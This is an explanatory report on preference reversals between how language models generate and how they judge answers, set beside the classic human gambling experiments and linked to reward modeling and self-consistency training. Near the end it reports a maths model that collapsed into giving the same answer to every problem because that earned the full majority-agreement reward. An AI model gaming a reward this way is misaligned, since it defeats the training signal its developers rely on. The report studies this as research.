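# Preference reversals between generating and judging in language models, and what they mean for reward modeling

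## How language models generate, judge and supply rewards

A language model is a program that continues text. People use the same model both to write answers and to judge them, including its own. A preference reversal occurs when a change in how the question is asked reverses the ranking of two options. For example, a model may write one kind of answer but prefer another when judging, or rate one response higher but pick the other in a direct comparison. Psychologists have documented such reversals in people since 1971. Reversals in language models also matter in practice because developers use judgments from both people and models to train further models.

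For example, Oh, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering Factor Level Preferences to Improve Human-Model Alignment*, had OpenAI's GPT-4o summarise Reddit posts. They prompted it to write five summaries of each post, aimed at scores from 1 to 5. For a post about an old gas bill, the summary aimed at a 3 was 61 words long and the one aimed at a 5 was 93. The longer one mentioned that the poster was new to Reddit, and human annotators preferred the shorter one. When GPT-4o judged two summaries it was given of a post about a cracked phone, one of 34 words and one of 28, it chose the shorter. When commenting on its own summaries, it also listed "unnecessary specifics", such as people's exact ages, as a fault.

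These two cases are limited evidence because they concern different posts, and GPT-4o still generally favoured longer summaries when judging. Oh and colleagues measured the influence of length across many pairs of summaries. They subtracted the number of pairs in which the shorter summary won from the number in which the longer one won, then divided by the total, including ties. A score of 1 means that the longer summary always wins, and 0 means that length makes no difference. GPT-4o scored 0.98 when writing and 0.39 when judging, while people scored 0.26. Without ties, 0.39 would mean that the longer summary wins about 69% of the time. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) found a similar rate with four model judges, which picked the longer draft in about 74% of the pairs they decided. Length almost determines which summary GPT-4o favours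 when it writes but has a weaker effect when it judges, so its preference can reverse on individual pairs.

### One network, several ways of asking

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The software writes an answer by drawing one token according to those probabilities, adding it to the text and running the model again. Because the draw is usually random, the same prompt can yield different answers.

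The same computation gives the probability of a text that somebody else wrote. The researcher feeds the text in, looks up the probability of each token given everything before it, and multiplies. Three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.9 have a joint probability of 0.18. Over hundreds of tokens such products become vanishingly small, so researchers add logarithms instead:

log P(answer | prompt) = Σ log P(token | prompt and earlier tokens)

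For the three tokens this comes to about −1.71, which is the *log-probability* of the text. Each further token adds zero or a negative number, so long texts tend to have lower log-probabilities than short ones, regardless of quality.

A language model that generates answers can also judge them when given a different prompt. The table lists the main *elicitation modes*, or ways of getting an answer from a model, using a sum as the example.

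| Elicitation mode | What the model receives | What the researcher reads |
|---|---|---|
| Free writing | "What is 7 + 8?" | The answer the model writes |
| Probability of a given answer | The question followed by "15" | The log-probability of "15" |
| Yes/no check | "7 + 8 = 15, True or False?" | The word the model writes, or the probabilities of "True" and "False" |
| Pointwise rating | The question, one answer and a request for a score from 1 to 10 | The score, or the average of the ten scores weighted by their probabilities |
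| Pairwise comparison | The question and two answers under the labels A and B | The letter the model writes |
| Probability report | The question, one answer and a request for the chance that it is right | The percentage the model writes |

A model's yes/no judgements and its written answers can both be scored in log-odds. For the judgements, *RankAlign* (Rodriguez, Ding and colleagues, 2025) adds up the probabilities of the various spellings of "yes", divides by the total for "no", and takes the logarithm. A model that puts 90% on "yes" and 10% on "no" has log-odds of ln 9, or about 2.2, and an even split gives 0. For the written answer, the paper uses log(p/(1−p)), where p is the probability of the answer's first token. When a model compares two responses, it may favour whichever comes first, so researchers shuffle the order or run every pair both ways round.

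People outside the developer often can't see a model's probabilities, so Oh, Kim and colleagues (2025) worked with target scores. In the published version of *Uncovering Factor-Level Preference to Improve Human-Model Alignment*, they treat log-probability as the direct measure of what a model prefers to write and the target score as a substitute. On two open models, target scores and log-probabilities had correlations of 0.975 (Llama 3.1 70B) and 0.82 (Mixtral). The support for GPT-4o is less direct. When they simply asked it for a summary, the result was more similar to the summaries aimed at a score of 5 (0.90) than to those aimed at a 1 (0.79).

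Every row of the table is next-token prediction by the same network with the same weights, and only the input text changes. Nothing in this design makes the answers agree. Training raises the probability of particular tokens after particular texts, and the ordinary training objective contains no term that compares the probability of "15" after the question with the probability of "True" after the equation. *Benchmarking and Improving Generator-Validator Consistency of LMs* (Li, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2023) reported that in September 2023 ChatGPT answered 15 to the question and "False" to the equation.

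In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) show that training can change the answers a model generates without fully changing which answers it judges correct. They taught eight open models invented facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease, using plain declarative sentences. They then continued the training on sentences that gave a new answer in place of the old one. The models gave the new answer to the open question, but when asked yes/no questions, they confirmed both the new answer and the old one. No training sentence had stated that the old answer was now wrong, and the models did not infer this.

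The two tasks also differ in difficulty, because a model gives a verdict by choosing among a few tokens, but to write an answer it must choose the right token from its whole vocabulary at every step. Davidson and colleagues compare this to the difference between a person recognising a name on a list and recalling it unprompted.

### From judgments to a reward

Judgments enter training mainly through a *reward model*, which scores responses so that another model can be trained to produce higher-scoring ones. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes the standard procedure. Developers start with a language model that can already follow instructions. They collect comparisons, in which a person (or a model standing in for one) sees a prompt with two responses and picks the better one, and they train the reward model on these picks. The language model then responds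 to new prompts, the reward model scores the responses, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model's weights to make high-scoring responses more probable.

The reward model is usually a converted language model. Developers replace the layer that outputs next-token probabilities with a small layer that turns the network's internal state at the last token into one number. The reward model therefore scores each response separately, even though it is trained on pairs of responses.

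The Bradley-Terry formula connects pairs to single scores. It supposes that each response has a hidden strength, and that the chance of A beating B is A's strength divided by the sum of the two. If we write each strength as e^r, where r is the reward, this becomes

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Suppose judges pick A over B 70% of the time. Then σ(r_A − r_B) = 0.7, so the reward difference is ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. For a 90% win rate, the difference is about 2.2. Only the difference affects the predicted choices, so rewards of 0.85 and 0 predict the same choices as rewards of 10.85 and 10.

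Training fits the reward model by minimizing the average penalty over all comparisons. The penalty for each comparison is −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected), which is small when the model scores the chosen response well above the rejected one. If response A beats response B in seven of ten comparisons, the average penalty is 0.69 when their rewards are equal. It falls to its minimum of 0.61 when A's reward is 0.85 higher than B's, and rises to 0.73 when A's reward is 2 higher, because the three wins for B then incur large penalties. The fitted difference is therefore 0.85, which corresponds to a 70% chance that A wins.

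The Bradley-Terry model assumes that observed choices are a noisy reflection of fixed strengths, so it treats the other 30%, B's three wins, as noise. This is reasonable if the judges were wavering, but less so if the disagreement comes from how they were asked, because the reward depends only on the prompt and the response. Suppose A wins 70% of side-by-side comparisons, while separate ratings put B ahead 70% of the time. If equal amounts of both kinds of data are pooled, A wins half the time, which gives a reward difference of zero. The reward model would then treat the two responses as equally good, although neither way of asking supports that.

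Developers can also skip the separate reward model. *Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a procedure that uses a model's verdicts on its own answers as the reward. Other methods use an implicit reward, calculated from the probabilities a model gives to responses.

### Noise, error, legitimate difference and reversal

When a model writes one thing and endorses another, there are at least four possible explanations, and they call for different responses.

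Some apparent reversals are just noise. Suppose a model picks A over B with probability 0.6 every time. Two runs of the identical prompt will then disagree 48% of the time (2 × 0.6 × 0.4). One pair of conflicting answers is therefore almost no evidence of a reversal, and a sound experiment runs both generation and judging repeatedly and compares how often each favors A. Repetition alone does not remove the effect of the order in which options appear, because that effect is systematic. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases*, each judge compared summaries from four systems on 200 articles, seeing every pair in both orders, which gave 2,400 verdicts per judge.

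Some disagreements between generating and judging are errors in one mode rather than differences in preference. ChatGPT made such an error when it judged 7 + 8 = 15 to be "False". Rodriguez and colleagues found another in Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google. The model's most probable next token after "Olives are a kind of" was "fruit", yet it answered "No" when asked whether olives are fruit. These questions have correct answers, so we can tell which mode failed. There is usually no correct answer about which of two summaries is better, which makes an error much harder to tell from a difference in taste.

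Generating and judging can also legitimately disagree because they answer different questions. Gemma-2-2B agreed that a poodle is a mammal but gave "mammal" a comparatively low probability as a continuation of "A poodle is a kind of". Rodriguez and colleagues count this as a discrepancy too, but it is hard to see why the model should change, since people who know that poodles are mammals still say "dog". The probability of generating an answer depends on what people usually say as well as what is true, and it is divided among all the acceptable answers. If a question has ten equally good answers, each might get a probability of 10%, even though the model should judge all ten correct.

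A *preference reversal* in the strict sense is a change in the order of preference that these explanations can't account for. The two responses and the standard of quality are the same in both modes, yet the order still flips reliably over many trials. This violates procedure invariance, the principle that equivalent ways of asking should yield the same order of preference. Researchers often have to argue that two questions are equivalent, because no measurement settles it.

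GPT-4o's summaries show how hard the standard is to meet. It helps that the writing and judging prompts both described a good summary as "a shorter piece of text that captures the essence of the original". But the writing prompt also asked for five summaries of different quality at once, and adding detail is an easy way to make them differ. A stricter test would have GPT-4o compare its own 61-word and 93-word summaries of the gas bill, repeatedly and in both orders.

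### Two meanings of "gap"

The literature has no settled vocabulary for the differences between generating and judging. Rodriguez and colleagues use "generator-validator gap" for disagreement, where a model rejects an answer it wrote or endorses one it would rarely write. The similar term "generation-verification gap" usually refers to accuracy. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026) describes it as the premise that a model verifies answers better than it generates them, and adds that this premise does not always hold. Davidson and colleagues object that the term covers several distinct phenomena, and they distinguish between recalling facts, solving problems and matters of taste.

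Following Song and colleagues, this report uses *generation-verification gap* to mean the average quality of a model's outputs after the model selects among them using its own verdicts, minus the average quality before selection. *Generator-validator consistency*, a term from Li and colleagues, means agreement between a model's answers and its verdicts, whether or not either is right.

A model's consistency and its gap can move in opposite directions. Suppose a model writes 100 answers, of which 60 are right. If it approves all 100, its consistency is perfect and its gap is zero, since selection removes nothing. If it approves only the 60 right ones, its consistency drops to 60%, while accuracy among the selected answers rises to 100%, a gap of 40 points. Because a model could earn a perfect consistency score by approving everything, Li and colleagues asked the generator in some tasks for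 a deliberately wrong answer half the time, which a consistent validator had to reject.

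## Experiments on preference reversal in people

Psychologists first found preference reversals in gambling. Bets suit this research because two bets with very different odds and prizes can have the same *expected value*, the average payout over many plays. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971) built pairs of this kind in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*. The safer bet in each pair offered a high chance of a modest win, such as a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1. The long shot offered a smaller chance of a large win, such as a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. On average, these two bets pay $3.95 and $3.94.

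In 1968, Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic of the Oregon Research Institute found that people's choices between bets depended mostly on the probabilities, while the prices they put on bets depended mostly on the amounts to win or lose. This led them to suspect that someone might choose the safer bet and still put a higher price on the long shot. Standard economic theory rules this out because it assumes procedure invariance, meaning that choices and prices reflect the same underlying value.

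In the first experiment, 173 students picked the bet they would rather play from each pair. About an hour later they saw the bets one at a time, imagined owning a ticket for each, and named the lowest price they would sell it for. They chose the safer bet about half the time, but in 83% of those cases they later asked a higher price for the long shot. When they chose the long shot, they priced the safer bet higher only 6% of the time.

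The students rated the strength of each preference from 1 (slight) to 4 (very strong). Their ratings for the safer bet averaged 3.10 when they later reversed and 3.06 when they did not, so indifference alone does not explain the reversals.

In the second experiment, 66 students named the most they would pay for each bet, instead of a selling price. The expected reversals became less common and the opposite ones more common. People tend to ask for more as sellers than they offer as buyers, and this gap was largest for long shots. Selling prices for long shots in the first experiment averaged $3.56 above expected value, while buying prices in the second averaged 4 cents below it.

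The second experiment used 49 pairs, enough to compare which features of the bets affected choices and which affected prices. The more the long shot's possible loss exceeded the safer bet's, the more students chose the safer bet (a correlation of 0.82), but losses had no such effect on prices. The ratio of the two prizes correlated 0.55 with the number of students who priced the long shot higher, but only −0.03 with choices.

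Fourteen students then played for real money, with a roulette wheel deciding the outcomes. They made every choice and set every price three times, and before the last round the experimenter reminded them of their earlier answers. To encourage honest prices, Lichtenstein and Slovic used a procedure that Becker, DeGroot and Marschak had proposed in 1964. The student names a selling price, and the wheel generates an offer. If the offer is at least as high as the price, the student sells the bet for the offer. Otherwise, the student plays the bet. Overstating the price can't raise the payment and may lose a good sale. For example, a student who values a bet at 400 points but asks for 550 will turn down an offer of 500. Even so, six of the 14 reversed every time they had chosen the safer bet, and five more did so some of the time.

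### The money pump

A transcript from Lichtenstein and Slovic records Lichtenstein questioning one student about his answers. Bet A gave an 11/36 chance of winning 1,600 points and otherwise lost 150. Bet B gave a 35/36 chance of winning 400 points and otherwise lost 100. Their expected values are nearly identical:

A: (11/36 × 1,600) − (25/36 × 150) ≈ 385

B: (35/36 × 400) − (1/36 × 100) ≈ 386

The student chose B all three times. He asked 500, 650 and finally 550 points for A, and 400 each time for B. Since the most he could win from B was 400, he had priced it as though he were certain to win. He defended the 550 by saying that it was about a third of the prize, which matched his chance of winning. He left out the 25/36 chance of losing 150 points.

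Lichtenstein then showed how someone could exploit the man's answers. She sells him A for 550 points, the value he gave it. He prefers B, so he swaps A for B. She buys B from him for 401 points, one more than he asked. He has lost 149 points without anyone spinning the wheel, and she has both bets again, so she can repeat the trades.

The first trade assumes that the student would buy at 550, his lowest selling price. People usually offer less as buyers, but he agreed to the trade when she proposed it. He quickly saw the problem but could not fix it. He said that pricing A below 400 would be "just to make myself look rational", and he remained sure that he would be happier playing B.

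Lichtenstein and Slovic interviewed 11 of the 14 students. Six changed an answer after a little persuasion, and three more did after hearing about the money pump. The other two never changed an answer. The interviewer pressed harder after each refusal, so the changes are weak evidence about which original answer was mistaken.

### Attempts to explain the effect away

College students playing for small sums might be careless, so Lichtenstein and Slovic (1972), in *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, repeated the experiment on the balcony of the Four Queens casino in Las Vegas, with a professional dealer and players who bought chips with their own money. Over ten weeks, 44 people completed 53 games of one to four hours each. Players' net results ranged from a loss of $82.75 to a gain of $83.50. Players who had chosen the safer bet priced the long shot higher 81% of the time,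 almost the same rate as among the students.

The casino game also included bad bets, which lose money on average. For these, a player's price was the amount they would pay to avoid playing. Each pair contrasted a small chance of a large loss with a large chance of a smaller one. If people set a price by starting from the largest amount at stake, they should price the bet with the large loss too harshly, even if they had just chosen it. They did so in 76% of such cases, while the opposite reversal occurred in 20%. This is evidence against the idea that players simply inflate their prices to keep the bets and enjoy the action, since that would have made the reversal less likely for bad bets. This result is less secure than the one for good bets because Lichtenstein and Slovic dropped about a third of the pairs, mostly ones in which a player had priced one bet as good and the other as bad.

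The economists Grether and Plott (1979) wrote in *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon* that they had designed their experiments "to discredit the psychologists' work as applied to economics". They paid one group a fixed seven dollars and let another play for real money. To stop early winnings from changing people's appetite for risk, they paid for only one decision, drawn at random at the end. In another experiment they avoided the language of selling, in case it triggered a habit of haggling, and asked for the exact sum that would be as good as the bet. The reversals remained under every condition.

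| Experiment | Chose safer bet, priced long shot higher (% of all pairs) | Chose long shot, priced safer bet higher (% of all pairs) | Safer-bet choices reversed | Long-shot choices reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lichtenstein and Slovic, selling prices, imaginary money | 42.5 | 3.1 | 83% | 6% |
| Same, buying prices, imaginary money | 27.1 | 12.7 | 51% | 27% |
| Same, selling prices, real money | 32.1 | 4.8 | 56% | 11% |
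| Lichtenstein and Slovic, casino, good bets | 38.2 | 5.2 | 81% | 10% |
| Grether and Plott, fixed payment | 29.0 | 5.7 | 59% | 11% |
| Same, real money | 26.4 | 8.4 | 73% | 13% |

Grether and Plott concluded that real money strengthened the effect, since the share of safer-bet choices that people reversed rose from 59% to 73%, excluding ties. Braga's (2003) review of this research, *Preference Reversal*, shows that this conclusion depends on how reversals are counted. The paid group chose the safer bet in 36% of pairs, compared with 49% without real money, so its reversals were a larger share of fewer safer-bet choices. As a share of all pairs, reversals fell slightly. Studies that report a reversal rate should therefore also report how often each of the four combinations of choice and price occurred.

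Practice seems to matter more than payment. When Pommerehne, Schneider and Zweifel had one group do the whole task twice in 1982, reversals of the expected kind fell from 32.5% of all pairs to 18.2%, by Braga's count, and the opposite kind rose from 5.6% to 8.4%. Grether and Cox (1996), in *The preference reversal phenomenon*, later studied repetition, feedback and trading in markets, and also reduced reversals.

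### Which answer shifts

The student in the interview ranked the bets one way when he chose between them and the opposite way when he priced them. This could happen in two ways. His preferences might be *intransitive*, forming a circle in which he prefers B to A, A to some sum of money, and that sum to B. Or procedure invariance might fail, so that the prices he named are not the sums he would treat as equal in value to the bets.

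In *The causes of preference reversal* (1990), Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman separated these explanations by adding choices between each bet and a fixed sum of money. The sum has to lie between the two prices. For this student, who priced A at 550 points and B at 400, it could be 450. Together with his choice of B over A, his two further choices would give one of four diagnoses.

| A or 450 points? | B or 450 points? | Diagnosis | Share of reversals in Tversky and colleagues |
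|---|---|---|---|
| A | 450 | Intransitive preferences | 10.0% |
| 450 | 450 | Price of the long shot too high | 65.5% |
| A | B | Price of the safer bet too low | 6.1% |
| 450 | B | Both prices wrong | 18.4% |

About 90% of the reversals came from a failure of procedure invariance, and about 84% involved a long shot that the person priced higher than their own choices implied. The method uses choices as the benchmark, so it can't show that choices are closer than prices to what people really want.

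The selling procedure encourages honest prices only if people's preferences satisfy certain axioms about compound gambles. Tversky and colleagues also addressed this problem by using prices only to rank the bets. People played whichever bet they had priced higher, so nobody had a reason to misstate a price.

They explain the high prices by *scale compatibility*, the principle that a feature of an option gets more weight when it is on the same scale as the answer. Prices and prizes are both in dollars, so the prize counts for more in pricing than in choosing. The principle also covers cases without risk. Tversky and colleagues found that people chose a smaller payment soon over a larger one later, but put a higher price on the larger one.

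### Prominence and separate evaluation

Reversals also occur between choosing and *matching*, where people fill in a missing number to make two options equally good. Braga describes a 1988 study by Tversky, Sattath and Slovic about traffic deaths in Israel. Program X would cut deaths to 500 a year at a cost of $55 million, and Program Y would cut them to 570 for $12 million. When people chose directly, 67% picked X. Other people saw the same programs with one cost missing and filled it in. Someone who thinks X would be as good as Y if X cost $40 million must prefer Y when X costs $55 million. Judged by the costs they filled in, only 4% of this second group preferred X.

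This is the *prominence effect*. When people choose, they tend to pick the option that is better on the attribute they consider more important, here the number of lives. Matching makes them set an exchange rate between lives and money, which gives the cost more influence. The effect also appears when the experimenter tells people which attribute matters more. When one job applicant was more competent and the other more creative, 65% of people chose the applicant who was stronger on whichever attribute the instructions called more important, but only 38% favoured that applicant in matching.

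Prominence can distort people's choices while scale compatibility distorts the prices they give, and the two effects can push in opposite directions. Irwin, Slovic and colleagues, in *Preference reversals and the measurement of environmental values*, predicted and found that people favoured cleaner air over better consumer goods when they chose between them, but favoured the goods when they said how much they would pay. A government that surveys the public about environmental policy could therefore get either ranking, depending on whether it asks for choices or prices.

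Preferences can reverse even when the response scale stays the same. In 1996 the behavioural scientist Christopher Hsee asked people what they would pay for two second-hand music dictionaries. One had 10,000 entries and was like new, and the other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. People who saw only one dictionary offered $24 on average for the intact one and $20 for the torn one. People who saw both offered $19 for the intact one and $27 for the torn one. Hsee's explanation is that a torn cover looks bad on its own, but few people know whether 10,000 entries is a lot until they see a dictionary with 20,000. Everybody answered in dollars, so scale compatibility can't account for this reversal. Human annotators for reward models also differ in whether they rate single responses or compare pairs.

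Hsee's result also makes the gambling experiments harder to interpret. Lichtenstein and Slovic's students saw two bets together when choosing and one at a time when pricing, so both the response scale and the presence of an alternative differed between the tasks. One student said his valuation of the long shot "changed because it wasn't being compared with something".

### Anchoring, constructed preferences and noise

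Lichtenstein and Slovic explained their results by anchoring. A person pricing an attractive bet starts from the prize and adjusts downward for the odds and the possible loss. Some students subtracted a fixed amount, and others multiplied the prize by the chance of winning and ignored the loss. The safer bet needs only a small adjustment, so a crude method causes little error, but the long shot needs a large one and is overpriced. A choice between two bets has no such starting point. Anchoring describes a sequence of steps and scale compatibility describes the resulting weights, so the two accounts are compatible and hard to tell apart from prices alone.

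Neither account settles whether people have a true preference that the question distorts. In 1972 Lichtenstein and Slovic still wrote as if people do, saying that their shortcuts "do an injustice" to an "underlying system of values". Slovic and others later argued for *constructed preferences*, meaning that in many cases people have no ranking stored in memory and work one out while answering, using whatever method the question suggests. On this view, a price and a choice can conflict without either misreporting an underlying preference. The two students who refused to change their answers fit this view well. However, the traffic and dictionary problems were unfamiliar to most people, and preferences about things people buy every week are probably more settled.

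Some economists suspect that noise explains much of the pattern. Lichtenstein and Slovic had considered this in 1971 with a simple model. Suppose that people truly prefer the safer bet in a proportion *p* of cases, and that they report the opposite of their true preference with probability *r* when choosing and *s* when pricing. A little algebra then gives the gap between the two kinds of reversal, as shares of all pairs:

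expected reversals − opposite reversals = (2p − 1)(s − r)

If the error rates in the two tasks are equal, the two kinds of reversal should be equally common. But if people mostly prefer one bet and make more errors in one task, noise alone can make one kind more common. Suppose that 20% of people truly prefer the safer bet, that 40% of choices are errors, and that 10% of price rankings are errors. Then in 30% of pairs people choose the safer bet but price the other higher, and in 12% they do the opposite.

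Lichtenstein and Slovic's data do not fit this model. In their first experiment, students chose the safer bet in 51% of pairs but priced it higher in only 12%. Noise could produce such a difference only if the choices were practically coin flips, but students chose the safer bet in 73% of the cases where they later priced it higher and in 48% of the rest. The results from Grether and Plott's paid group, however, fit the model if about 12% of true preferences were for the safer bet, with error rates of 32% in choosing and 8% in pricing. This fit is weak evidence, since three adjustable numbers can often match three independent proportions, but it means that noise remains a possible explanation for the most famous replication with real money. The results from the group with fixed pay do not fit the model for any valid error rates.

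*Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* (O'Donoghue, Sprenger and colleagues, 2026) develops this point further. Suppose a lottery is worth $5 to someone, and an experimenter compares it with a sure $4. The person's random errors average zero in both choices and valuations, but have a standard deviation of $3 in choices and $1 in valuations. This person will choose the sure $4 about 37% of the time, but will value the lottery below $4 only about 16% of the time. They will look more cautious when choosing than when valuing, even though their preference is the same.

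If people have stable preferences and their errors are symmetric, each person should favour the same option more than half the time in both tasks. This is a weaker requirement than equal percentages, and with some further assumptions it also applies to the totals for a group. O'Donoghue and colleagues checked it on 323 earlier experiments. Under the usual test, which requires equal percentages, choices were significantly more cautious in 56% of the experiments. Under the weaker requirement, they could reject stable preferences in only 20%.

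This does not show that preferences are stable, because group totals are an imprecise test. O'Donoghue and colleagues also had data from two recent studies in which the same people made choices and gave valuations. Assuming that preferences and errors follow normal distributions, they rejected stable average preferences in about 80% of 84 sets of experiments. But people were more cautious when choosing in only about half of the sets, and when valuing in the other half. If these results hold up, procedure invariance does fail, but the long-standing claim that choices make people more cautious is too general.

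Shubatt and Yang (2024), in *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity*, argue that noise can also push answers in a particular direction. For example, a 19% chance of $23.50 and a 94% chance of $4.75 are both worth about $4.47 on average. People who are unsure how to value a bet tend to set a price closer to the middle of the range of possible prices. The middle is $11.75 for the riskier bet, so its price goes up. It is about $2.38 for the safer bet, so its price goes down, but by less, because a nearly certain payment is easy to compare with cash. A direct choice between the bets involves no price range, so it is noisy but not biased.

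This suggests that changing the units in which people state values should remove the reversal. Shubatt and Yang had some of their 151 participants value bets in cash, and others state what chance of winning $24 would be as good as each bet. Those who answered in cash valued the long shots more highly, even though people generally chose the safer bets. The safer bets were valued more highly when people answered in probabilities, and the overall reversal disappeared. A parallel experiment with delayed payments gave the same result.

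Scale compatibility predicts the same switch, because people answering in probabilities should give more weight to probability. Participants' reported uncertainty is better evidence for Shubatt and Yang's account. They said they were 56% more uncertain about long shots than about safer bets when answering in cash, but 16% less uncertain when answering in probabilities.

Noise and a systematic shift may well both contribute to reversals. Alós-Ferrer, Granić and colleagues (2015), in *Preference Reversals*, found that people took longer over choices that they later reversed, and they explain this by both imprecise preferences and a tendency to overprice long shots. Collins and James (2015) likewise attribute reversals to a combination of response format and random choice.

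### Tests for a true reversal

To establish a reversal, researchers therefore need to measure the same person repeatedly in both modes. Lichtenstein and Slovic acknowledged that the casino experiment is weak in this respect because players answered each question only once. The interviewed student's answers are better evidence on this point, since he chose B all three times and priced A higher all three times. Six answers are few, and he may have remembered the earlier ones, but symmetric noise around a stable preference is unlikely to produce this pattern.

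The reversals should also go mostly in one direction. If people switch from the safer bet to the long shot about as often as they switch the other way, random error alone could explain the reversals. A lopsided result is not enough by itself, because unequal error rates can produce one. With repeated answers, researchers can estimate the error rate in each mode, calculate the gap between the two directions that noise would create, and check whether the observed gap is larger.

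Finally, the researcher should find out which response shifts, and why. Adding a third option, as Tversky and colleagues did with a sum of money, shows whether the price or the choice is inconsistent with the person's other answers. To find out why it shifts, the researcher should change one thing at a time. Asking people to price two bets side by side adds a comparison while keeping the dollar scale. Asking them to value each bet separately, but in probabilities instead of dollars, changes only the scale.

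## Experiments in which models check their own answers

Sums and trivia questions have right answers, so researchers can measure how often a model's answers agree with its judgments of those answers, and also which of the two is more accurate. By contrast, a person who prices one bet higher and then chooses the other has not made a factual error, because which bet is better depends only on their own preferences.

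### Generator and validator queries

Li and colleagues measured consistency with two prompts. They first gave the model a generator query, which requests an answer in free text. In one example, they asked for a correct and an incorrect answer to 89541 − 9374, and the model wrote 80167 and 98815. They separately gave the same model a validator query, which repeats the question with one of those answers and asks whether the computation is correct. A consistent model responds "True" to 80167, which it had given as the correct answer, and "False" to 98815.

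Some queries ask the generator for an incorrect answer, so that a validator can't score perfectly by approving everything. An item counts as consistent only if the validator responds "True" to an answer requested as correct or "False" to one requested as incorrect. If the two kinds of query are equally common, a validator that always responds "True" scores 50%.

In other tasks, the model had to choose between two options. For example, it had to make the sentence "The economy is bad" more humorous, then say which was funnier, the original or its own rewrite, when shown the two labelled A and B. Here Li and colleagues randomised the order, so a validator that always picked A would also score 50%.

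| Task | What the model writes | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | Alpaca-30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | Right and wrong answers to a sum | 75.6% | 67.7% | 53.9% |
| Plan arithmetic | An equation with one number changed to reach a target | 62.0% | 66.0% | 50.2% |
| Prompt prioritization | A text that fits an assigned persona, on a topic that conflicts with it | 52.0% | 79.6% | 49.0% |
| Question answering | A correct and a misleading answer to a trivia question | 95.3% | 89.6% | 79.9% |
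| Style transfer | A rewrite in a given style | 94.3% | 92.6% | 74.6% |
| Harmful questions | A harmless or a harmful reply | not scored | not scored | 51.6% |
| Average | | 75.8% | 79.1% | 59.9% |

These figures, from June 2023, look better than they are because guessing would score 50%. A common correction subtracts the chance rate and divides by the room above it:

corrected score = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance)

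GPT-4's average then becomes 0.52, about halfway between guessing and perfect agreement. Alpaca-30B, a small open model, gets 0.20.

Low consistency does not show whether the model failed at generating or at judging. In one prompt prioritization item, the model was given the persona of a gun control advocate and asked to write about the benefits of the Second Amendment. It wrote that the right to bear arms is critical. When asked who was more likely to have written this, it picked an advocate of the Second Amendment. The item counts as inconsistent, but the judgment was sensible and the writing had strayed from the persona.

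Newer models still disagree with themselves on some tasks. In *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026) tested ten models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 491 concepts such as Bayes' rule. Each model produced something with a stated property and then judged whether its output had that property. Corrected for chance, scores averaged 0.89 when the models checked their own examples of a concept. The models did worse when they had to rewrite a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" became the right answer, and then solve it. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.31, and GPT-5.2 scored 0.13, which is within the margin of error of guessing. Here too, the mistake could be in either step, since a model may leave a correct option in the question it rewrites.

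### Training a model to agree with itself

Li and colleagues also tried to remove the inconsistency by *consistency fine-tuning*, which doesn't require knowing the right answers. They collected Alpaca-30B's answers and verdicts, discarded every pair that disagreed, and trained the model on the remaining answers and verdicts. They then repeated the process with the new model.

Average consistency rose from 65.1% to 85.9% after one round and 94.1% after three. (The starting figure is higher than in the table because the model could reason step by step in the two arithmetic tasks.) Training on all the pairs, including the inconsistent ones, left consistency at 63.4%, so the gain came from the filter. Consistency also rose from 66% to 87% on writing styles that were absent from the training data.

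Accuracy improved too, but mostly in the first round. Averaged over the six tasks, the generator's score rose from 0.64 to 0.76 and the validator's from 0.80 to 0.87. Two more rounds added eight points of consistency, but the generator's score fell to 0.74 and the validator's rose only to 0.88. Consistency and accuracy diverged most clearly in plan arithmetic, where consistency rose from 82.4% to 97.0% between the first and third rounds while the share of correct answers fell from 63.1% to 47.5%.

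A little algebra shows why agreement can improve accuracy and why it can also fail to. Suppose that the generator is right with probability g, and that the validator approves right answers with probability a and wrong ones with probability b. The share of right answers among those it approves is

ga / (ga + (1 − g)b)

With g = 0.6, a = 0.9 and b = 0.3, this is 82%, up from 60% before filtering. The filter helps whenever a is larger than b. But suppose the model has learned the wrong date for a battle. It writes the true date 20% of the time, approves the true date 20% of the time, and approves the false one 90% of the time. Only 5% of the approved answers are then right, and training on them would reinforce the mistake. Average accuracy can rise even if filtering makes the data worse on many questions like this one.

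*Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues, 2025) reports an extreme case involving another kind of agreement. A 7-billion-parameter maths model was rewarded whenever its answer matched the most common of its 32 answers to the same problem. On one set of problems, its accuracy first rose about as fast as with training on the true answers, then collapsed after several hundred steps, just as the reward rose sharply. By then the model was giving nearly the same final answer to every problem, which earns the full reward because its 32 answers to each problem agree.

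Mancoridis and Hitzig found a related pattern in ten models as released. The more consistent models more often reproduced medical mistakes that physicians had confirmed as errors, even after the researchers controlled for benchmark scores. This is a correlation in one field, so it does not show that consistency causes errors, but it is evidence against using self-consistency to choose a model for medical work.

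### Writing better than judging

Whether models are better at writing answers or judging them was already in dispute in 2023. West, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *The Generative AI Paradox*, argued that models write at an expert level without the understanding that a person would need to do so. If g stands for performance at generating and u for performance at understanding, their hypothesis for a task t is

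g(human, t) = g(model, t) ⇒ u(human, t) − u(model, t) > ε

where ε is some reasonably large margin. In other words, a person who writes as well as the model should understand the material noticeably better.

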